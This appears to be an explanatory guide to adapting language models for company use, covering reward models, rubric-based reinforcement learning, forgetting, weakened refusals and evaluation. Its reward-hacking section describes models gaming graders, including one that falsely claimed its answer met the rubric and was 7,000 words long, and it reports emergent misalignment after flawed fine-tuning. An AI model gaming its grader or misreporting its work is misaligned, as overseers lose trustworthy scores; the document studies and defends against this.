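*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Russian company T-Tech, found no benefit to the company from including its own preferences in a reward model's training data. T-Tech adapted Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to serve more than 200 internal applications. It trained one reward model on general Russian-language comparisons and another on a mixture of general and in-house ones, then ran the same reinforcement learning with each.

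A language model compared the results with a baseline model's answers to requests taken from the company's real traffic:

| Model | In-house score | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.00 | 259 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning, general reward model | 70.73 | 286 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning, in-house reward model | 68.58 | 362 tokens |

Training with the in-house reward model still improved on supervised fine-tuning, but it scored about two points lower than training with the general one and led to answers that were 27% longer. The in-house reward model was also slightly worse on a public test. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that it had learned superficial features of style from the in-house comparisons. They kept the general reward model and used company data in other parts of the training.

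This is one study at one company, and a two-point difference could partly be chance. Better in-house comparisons, for example from specialists who checked each answer against its source, might have given a different result. But the study is a good reason to test a general reward model before paying for thousands of in-house ratings.

Length was a problem with the general comparisons too. In trials on a smaller model, DPO raised the score on a public test from 74.9 to 85.1, but the average answer grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Choosing more pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred barely helped. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone was worse, because the model learned to pad its answers by adding further questions and answering them.

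The team solved this by reducing the reward for answers that were much longer than a larger model's answers to the same prompt and making the drift penalty ten times stronger. The resulting model scored 86.0 with answers averaging 1,220 tokens, so the extra length had not been necessary for a high score. The length penalty does not directly improve accuracy, but shorter answers are easier for people to check.

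T-Tech also separated correctness from style when it tested its models. For sorting and data-extraction tasks, which made up about 63% of its traffic, it compared outputs with reference answers that people had checked. For summaries and other free text, it wrote a checklist of objective and subjective items for each request. People applied the checklists, and their overall verdicts were matched well by a rule under which an answer loses if it fails an objective item, and the subjective items decide only if neither answer fails one. For newly written text, the rule agreed with those verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the objective items alone. A company can also turn such checklists into a training reward, with a program or another model applying them.

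## Training against a grader or rubric

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores from a grader. The grader may be a program that checks whether an extracted date matches the contract, or an AI model that applies a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria). A grader applies written rules that experts can read and correct, whereas a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. The grader can then score hundreds of thousands of answers without further work from the experts.

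### Sampling, scoring and updating

The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, as it does with a reward model.

A common way to calculate the update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula as

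advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question five times and scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a right answer also reinforces any faulty step in it. If all five answers get the same score, high or low, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

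Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It also magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 give the same advantages (+2 for the first and −0.5 for the rest) as scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If that 0.01 difference is only noise in the grader, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from the difference between 1 and 0.

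### Conditions for success

OpenAI has published conditions a task should meet before anyone tries this method. OpenAI is closing its own service, but the reasons for these conditions apply to any supplier's version.

As with labels, experts who work independently should agree on the answers. If they don't, each reference answer will reflect the view of whichever expert wrote it, and the grader will reward an interpretation on one question and penalize the same interpretation on another.

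The model must also succeed at the task some of the time before this training starts, because the method can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If the model never succeeds, supervised fine-tuning may get it to the point where it sometimes does.

The model learns from a question only if its answers to that question get different scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a pass-or-fail grader gives every answer the same score. If each of *G* answers passes with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight answers per question, it happens 43% of the time when the model's success rate is 10% and 92% of the time when it is 1%, so the model learns least from the questions it most often gets wrong. This is why OpenAI's *Reinforcement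 fine-tuning use cases* recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve.

Finally, the answers should be hard to guess. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before each lucky answer. OpenAI suggests adding categories or asking for a short written answer. Skewed data cause a similar problem. If 90% of the claims in an insurer's training data are valid, a model that always writes "valid" gets an average score of 0.9.

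OpenAI advises starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, which is enough to find out whether a task meets these conditions.

### Half marks for a lucky guess

OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer security questionnaires for a fictional company. The model has to return "yes", "no" or "needs review", along with a short explanation. A program checks the first field against the reference answer, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1 using the company's security policy. The total is

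score = 0.5 × field + 0.5 × explanation

A lucky "yes" with a worthless explanation therefore gets 0.5, while an answer with the wrong field but a mostly correct explanation, scored at 0.75, gets only 0.375. If a group contained just these two answers, training would reinforce the guess.

A team could multiply the two scores instead, so that the guess earns nothing. But then every answer with the wrong field also scores zero, and more groups will have no variation in score to learn from. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard compromise in part of their reward. They multiply the main score by penalties that cannot fall below 0.4 or 0.5, so a faulty answer loses much of its score but not all.

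The example has two other weaknesses that a real project should avoid. First, the policy appears only in the grader's instructions, so the model being trained never sees it and has to discover the company's practices by trial and error. It can easily guess "yes" but is unlikely to guess a specific detail such as a 30-day deletion period. Second, the grader's instructions give 0.5 to an explanation that says the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't confirm. In a real questionnaire, that explanation would give a customer an unsupported assurance, so it should probably score zero.

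### Turning expert judgement into a rubric

For longer answers, a grading model usually checks the answer against each criterion in a rubric. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a rubric draw on expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as desired content, give more weight to what matters most, and contain only criteria that a grader can check one at a time.

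One of their sample rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. It gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 12 for explaining the caution, showing the steps and using the patient's data. An answer that recommended ten times that dose but met every other criterion would still earn 17 of the 22 points, or 77%. If a team considers such an error disqualifying, the scoring has to reflect that, for example by setting the total to zero when the dose is wrong.

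Mehta and colleagues describe how experts at Surge AI write criteria. The expert first reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants. In one example, a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish. A criterion based on a literal reading of the request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Each criterion should cover the smallest unit that still means something, and factual criteria should include the correct answer so that the grader doesn't have to recall it.

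The expert then tests each criterion on the grading model. They mark a sample answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same verdict. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged "his heart", so its author had to define alliteration more precisely.

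Building a rubric doesn't have to take much of experts' time. At Vanguard, experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, compared the rubric's scores with the experts' grades, and used the rubric to train a small model to rewrite queries. Pass-or-fail scores varied within only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% for a graded score that combined the rubric with search results.

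The practical gain was small. The trained model's queries put a passage containing the answer in the top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% for the users' original wording. Vanguard's headline improvement of 6% compares it with a model trained on pass-or-fail scores, which reached 68.0% and so did worse than no rewriting. The test used public general-knowledge questions, not Vanguard's financial documents.

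### The evidence for rubrics

Much of the evidence that rubric training works comes from firms that sell this training or the data for it. Scale AI produced *Rubrics as Rewards* and co-produced *Chasing the Tail*, and Surge AI produced the 2026 study of expert-written rubrics. Vanguard, by contrast, uses the method.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared several training signals:

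| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer produced most of the improvement, and rubrics added three or four points. The paper's gain of up to 31% on HealthBench is relative to graders that had neither. AI-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors', as long as the AI had a good reference answer to work from. But GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that grader accepts. This concern applies less to the gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

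In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied graders that can tell good answers from bad ones but not excellent answers from good ones. Training shifts the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so grading errors among those do the most harm. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the formula for the best possible result puts 63% of the trained model's answers in what was the top-scoring tenth. Ranking the other answers correctly does little to make up for ranking errors within that tenth.

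The rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone were weak in this range. Their scores matched GPT-4.1's own preference in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, and two answers that both fully satisfy a rubric tie. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 compare the two best answers to each question and add criteria that distinguished them. For a patient with alarming symptoms, one such criterion was whether the answer called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After several rounds, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs was still only 49.2% at best.

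Better rubrics produced better models. On health questions, the model trained with refined rubrics beat a fixed competitor 34.4% of the time, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs with the initial rubrics, performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence than the win rate because it relies on doctors' criteria, whereas GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons.

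Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 900 tasks such as business writing and scheduling, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. It also improved on two outside tests with their own graders, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%, which suggests it had learned more than how to satisfy the grader used in training. These tests mostly measure whether a model follows detailed instructions, not whether its facts are right. The results come from a single training run, and the study did not train a second model on AI-written criteria, so it can't show that the model improved because experts wrote the criteria.

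Sales material deserves more caution. Scale AI reports that a small model trained with a legal rubric predicted the winners of court cases with 79.49% accuracy, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1, on a test of 41 cases. Those percentages match 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the lead is apparently a single case. Scale AI doesn't explain on the page what happened to the other two cases.

### Higher scores, worse answers

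As with reward models, a model can learn to raise its score from a grader without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. The simplest way is to claim that the work is done. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models trained on science questions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics, then trained it against a grader. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for statements about their own correctness or compliance.

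One task was to derive a physics formula. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it a perfect score, while a competing answer with actual formulas got 0.648. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore such claims and regraded the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their final comparison, they used a different grader that had to quote the text that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations were in the answer. Any team that uses a grading model could adopt this safeguard.

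Less obvious exploitation of a grader is harder to stop. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

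The grader made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. It credited two-part criteria when the answer met only one part, inferred statements the answer never made, or accepted text that was on the right topic but made a different claim. A stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. Criteria that each require one specific statement should reduce all three.

A better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. The model learned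 to include more, and its longer answers contained more false claims.

Answers became less accurate as the rubric score rose, which is the most important result here for anyone who wants accuracy. However, AI models gave the overall verdicts, and a panel of doctors might weigh completeness against length differently. The study comes from Scale AI, and a finding that counts against the company's own method is more credible than its sales figures.

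### Catching it during training

A second grader that plays no part in training can reveal the problem early. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) had two models grade the same answers every 20 steps. In one medical training run, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger model from another developer peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The warning sign is that one score fell while the other rose, since a gap alone could mean that one grader is stricter. The stronger model cost at least 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

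The researchers also left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score given by the stronger grader late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. But all the versions had peaked at 67% to 70% much earlier, so stopping training near the peak would have helped more.

A second grader that uses the same rubric will overlook whatever the rubric omits. It is therefore worth having another model compare answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and having experts read some of them. The experts should see answers from before and after training in random order, without the scores. They should also read some of the highest-scoring answers, where exploitation is most likely to show up.

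Teams should track each part of the score separately. In the security questionnaire, if both parts start at 0.5 and the yes-or-no field improves to 0.9, the total rises to 0.7 even if the explanations don't improve. OpenAI's service reports each grader's score for this reason. With a rubric, teams should separate the criteria that reward content from those that penalise errors. In the medical run with the strong grader, the trained model met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, while its result on the error criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

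A team should also use these checks to choose which version of the model to keep. OpenAI's service automatically saves the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores, but those scores come from the training grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak grader, that score was highest at or near the end of training, well after the answers had stopped improving. A team that relies on the automatic choice could discard its best model, so it should pause the job at intervals and save checkpoints to test independently.

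## What else changes in the model

A bank that trains a model to sort complaints may find that the model now writes worse French, gives shorter answers or complies with requests it used to refuse. This can happen because all of a model's abilities depend on the same weights. Take one weight matrix *W*, which turns a list of numbers *x* into *Wx*. A training step on a complaint *x*₁ changes *W* by −η*g**x*₁ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. For any other input *x*₂, the output then changes by

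−η*g*(*x*₁ · *x*₂)

This is zero only if the two lists of numbers have no direction in common. The pretraining data included French, so the loss rose whenever the model's French got worse. The complaints contain no French, so the loss on them can keep falling while the model's French gets worse.

### Forgetting in small and large models

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) measured such changes in three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights. The study trained each model with LoRA on up to 15,000 public examples from healthcare, law or finance, and repeated every run three times. It then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers, out of all the answers listed.

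| Model | Before training | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Gemma-2, the most truthful model at the start, lost 13% of its TruthfulQA score after healthcare training and 11% after finance training. Llama 3.2 improved slightly after law and finance training. Because the models responded differently, which an average would obscure, a company can't assume that another model's result applies to its own. These models are very small by 2026 standards, and TruthfulQA does not measure accuracy in healthcare, law or finance.

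Larger models also change, often in ways that the usual tests miss. In *CapTrack*, a study done at Thomson Reuters, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven models with up to 80 billion weights to law and medicine. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general-knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages. (These percentages are relative to the original model's score.) Llama models wrote answers that were 36% shorter after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, and Gemma models complied with incomplete requests 55% less often.

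Some of these changes may be welcome. For example, a law firm might prefer shorter answers. The losses depended more on the model's family than on its size. They also depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 12.7%, while DPO under matched conditions lowered it by less than 3%.

### "RL's Razor"

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers and used no drift penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on the new task and six general benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities,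 while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

The researchers explain this by how far each version had drifted from the original on the new task's questions:

drift = average over new-task questions of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

As in the drift penalty, π₀ is the original model and π is the trained model. Here, though, KL is the average of log(π₀(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)) over the original model's answers.

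Suppose a model is asked whether an insurer's policy covers a claim, and it does. The original model writes "Yes" 70% of the time, "Covered" 20% and a wrong answer 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct wordings, so the shares might become 77%, 22% and 1%, a drift of 0.14. If the company's labelled examples always use "Covered", supervised fine-tuning might produce shares of 1%, 98% and 1%, a drift of 2.9, although both trained models are right 99% of the time.

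In a small image-recognition network, this measure of drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, drift accounted for 71%. When the researchers trained the small network on the correct labels that required the least drift, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from training on answers close to the model's own, which a team can also do with supervised fine-tuning.

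Training on one correct wording can cause wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 20% probability to each of three wordings that approve a claim, and 40% to "Declined". If it outputs the most probable wording, it declines the claim, although approval has a total probability of 60%. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that a similar effect can make a model worse at a task it had mastered, even when every new label is correct. This happens when the examples favour one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning causes no errors under the same conditions. The proof covers a simple classifier with exact updates, so it establishes a possible cause of forgetting but doesn't show how much this matters in large models.

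### Later tests of the claim

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same main result. They trained models either by fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model or by reinforcement learning, then tested them on other tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: new task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: new task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
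|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Drift predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, though with only six results per combination. High drift is a useful warning, but the old abilities still need testing when drift is low.

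The strongest challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five image-and-text tasks in succession. With the best standard reinforcement-learning method, accuracy averaged 70.1% immediately after training on each task, but 55.9% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. A company that retrains one model for each department in turn is training it in a similar way.

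Luo and colleagues argue that drift matters on the old tasks, and that drift on the new task predicts forgetting only when the tasks are similar. They prove that the average score on an old task can change by at most

*B*√(*HD*/2)

where *B* is the range of possible scores, *H* the maximum answer length in tokens and *D* the average drift per token on that task. For scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a drift of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A drift of 0.01 gives a limit of 100 points, which is no protection at all. To calculate *D*, a company needs inputs from the old task and a copy of the old model.

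Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within a single run. A question that the model always answers correctly no longer affects training, so later updates can undo what the model learned. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and fine-tuned fresh models on them, in their original order or shuffled. On coding problems, a Llama model trained in the original order ended an average of 12.4 points below its best result on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced forgetting.

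### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Ordinary company data rarely contains refusals, so training on it can weaken this behaviour without raising the loss.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless public data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General collections of instructions and answers usually caused such a rise, even with only 1,600 examples. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions rarely did. Full training raised the share more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of the harmful requests before training on general instructions, 34% to 59% after training with LoRA, and 54%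 to 84% after full training.

The models' internal numbers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In all 138 versions, a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly using the numbers at the end of the request. The change appeared at the last position before the answer, where the numbers for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones.

These results suggest that training on friendly customer-service replies is riskier than training on one-word categories, but a company shouldn't rely on that. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same Llama model answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests after LoRA training on medical exam questions, whereas Cao and colleagues found at most 1.4%. Differences in training settings and tests may explain the gap. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found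 that seemingly unimportant changes to the training set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can change with the choice of benchmark and of the model or program that scores the responses.

In Paramkusham's small models, the effect was modest. The share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 did not refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training, but only to 2.2% after legal training. A large rise matters a great deal in a public chatbot but may matter little in an internal tool that sorts invoices.

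### Flawed data and misconduct elsewhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on flawed data for a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misconduct as broad but uneven across test questions. They found that training shifted the model's internal state in similar directions on training and test questions, which may be why a narrow flaw spreads. The model's internal state before the narrow training helped predict how it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere, so correcting the data is probably safer than relying on training settings.

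With normal company data, emergent misalignment is less likely than weaker refusals, which can occur even when no examples are flawed. In a second set of runs, Paramkusham altered about 60% of the training examples by adding misleading statements and, in one dataset, some wrong labels. These scattered errors did not consistently worsen truthfulness or refusals, but the study did not test for misconduct on unrelated topics. The risk of emergent misalignment seems greater when examples are bad in the same way, such as years of sales advice that misled customers. A company should remove such material anyway, because the model would learn to give the same advice.

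### Remedies and their costs

Mixing general examples into the fine-tuning data makes the loss cover some of the model's old abilities too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. In this model, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone minimises the loss by giving the old behaviour zero probability, but if a share λ of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps probability λ at the minimum.

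*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined general data with a drift penalty in experiments on models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. A weak penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without hurting performance on the new task. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced performance on the new task. T-Tech, the Russian company that adapted Qwen3-32B, used about 80% general and 20% in-house data for the part of its training that covered everyday requests.

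However, general data are not a reliable remedy by themselves. Thede and colleagues found that adding such data protected some abilities and harmed others. The added data also have to contain the behaviour the team wants to keep. Paramkusham tried to protect refusals by mixing in a public collection of preferred chatbot answers, but most of these were helpful answers rather than refusals. With this mix, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 did not refuse after healthcare training rose by a further 45 percentage points. Some of the runs also used far more domain data than the originals, which makes the overall comparison less reliable.

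**Making smaller updates.** A lower learning rate, a lower LoRA rank or a drift penalty keeps the model closer to the original. In Thede and colleagues' tests, lower ranks reduced both forgetting and the gain on legal tasks. Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate could not match the new-task accuracy of a higher one, even with more passes over the data.

More selective limits on weight changes may interfere less with learning new tasks. Luo and colleagues penalised changes only to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Final accuracy over the five tasks rose from 55.9% to 67.3%, while accuracy immediately after each task fell by only 0.3 points. However, this penalty has no effect in a company's first training run, because there are no earlier tasks from which to choose the weights.

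Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, but it can leave the model less accurate on the new task than fine-tuning would. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it improved instruction following by about 7 points less than fine-tuning did, though it improved arithmetic much more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that models learned a science task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

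Chen and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to the training questions, a program keeps the correct ones, and the team fine-tunes the model on them for one pass. The updated model writes new answers for the next pass. The method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. Generating the answers only once, from the original model, did not prevent forgetting. Like reinforcement learning, the method needs a reliable way to check answers and can only reinforce what the model already writes.

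**Averaging with the original weights.** A team can calculate

*W* = *W*₀ + λ(*W*₁ − *W*₀)

where *W*₀ are the original weights, *W*₁ the trained ones and λ a number between 0 and 1. It takes little computing power, and the team can try several values of λ without retraining. But when Thede and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this, every reduction in forgetting came with a smaller gain on legal tasks. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), merging did not reduce forgetting at all.

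Merging has worked better for combining specialised versions of one model. At T-Tech, training for tool use lowered the score on in-house requests from 66.0 to 62.7, so Tsymboi and colleagues trained separate versions for general requests, instructions and tool use, then merged them. The merged model scored 69.6 on those in-house requests, about a point below the version trained for general requests alone.

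A remedy can also fail without anyone noticing. Paramkusham tried to restore refusals with DPO, but the loss stayed at about 0.69, the value for a model that has learned nothing from the comparisons. The loss is worth checking before concluding that a method doesn't work.

### Tests before and after training

To find side effects, a team has to test the original and adapted models on the same questions with the same settings, and it should compare the results question by question. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training may still have lost 60 correct answers and gained 60 others.

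More than one training run is advisable, especially when measuring refusals. Cao and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests a model answered could vary by up to 26 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

Reading some of the scored answers also helps, because a scoring program can miss refusals. The first version of Paramkusham's study reported that Llama 3.2 failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests before legal training and 70% after. The scoring program had searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. The corrected figures were 8.5% before training and 10.2% after.

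Thede and colleagues have published their code and about 19,300 test items covering many of the abilities in this list. A company should add examples from its own work.

| Possible damage | Test for both versions | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge or reasoning | General knowledge, mathematics and coding questions | Accuracy, and which answers became wrong |
| Less truthful answers | Questions that invite a common misconception | Share of true answers |
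| Weaker language skills | The same questions in every language that users need | Accuracy in each language |
| Ignored instructions | Requests with a required format or length | Share that pass an automatic check |
| Worse multi-step work | Long conversations, tool calls and questions with sources | Consistency, correct tools and correct citations |
| Changed style | Ordinary requests with no instructions about style | Length, layout and coverage of the main points |
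| Poor handling of incomplete requests | Requests that lack a necessary detail | Share where it asks, guesses or refuses |
| Weaker refusals | At least two public sets of harmful requests | Share answered, using two scoring methods |
| Excessive refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Share refused |
| Misconduct on other topics | Open questions far from the training data | Harmful or deceptive answers that reviewers find |
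| Damage to earlier company tasks | Saved test sets from those tasks | Accuracy on each task |

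## Testing the adapted model

### What counts as an error

The same outputs can get very different scores depending on what counts as an error, so a team should define that before testing. In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on one company's internal documents and tested it on 707 questions. The share of acceptable answers rose from 52.8% to 91.5%, but "acceptable" included partly correct answers. The study also gives an average score in which a partly correct answer earns half a mark, and the two figures together imply that only about 65% of the final answers were fully correct. The 65% is the relevant figure for someone who needs a fully correct answer, such as an engineer looking up a pressure limit.

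The definition of success can also change which model scores higher. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 135 simulated hospital office tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, with an average of about 13 checks per task. Using their developers' own tools for operating a computer, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.4%. But Claude passed every check on 36.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on only 26.7%. The second measure is more useful to a hospital because one wrong code can invalidate a whole request.

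For longer texts, the team has to choose whether to measure the error rate per sentence or per document, since a vendor could truthfully advertise either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, or about 0.65% of all sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, about 12% of notes would contain a serious hallucination (1 − 0.9935²⁰).

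Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose an insurer loses $400 on average when its model wrongly pays a claim and $3,000 when it wrongly refuses one. Model A wrongly pays 2% of claims and wrongly refuses 0.5%, so it is right 97.5% of the time and its errors cost an average of $23 per claim. Model B makes each kind of error on 1% of claims, so it is right 98% of the time, but its errors cost an average of $34 per claim.

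If nobody can quantify the harm from errors, a team can sort them by severity. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, counted an error as major if it affected diagnosis or treatment. Ten of the 19 hallucinations were major, including five of the six in which the model had invented something.

### Choosing and separating the test items

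As with labelling, the items should be a random sample of real inputs, with any extra rare cases weighted back to their real share.

Splitting the labelled examples into training and test sets at random is often a mistake. Suppose an insurer has 40 letters from one hospital, all on the same template. If it randomly assigns 20% of all its letters to the test set, that set will include about eight of the 40, and the rest will be in the training set. The model can then do well on those eight by recognising the template, which won't help with a letter from a new hospital.

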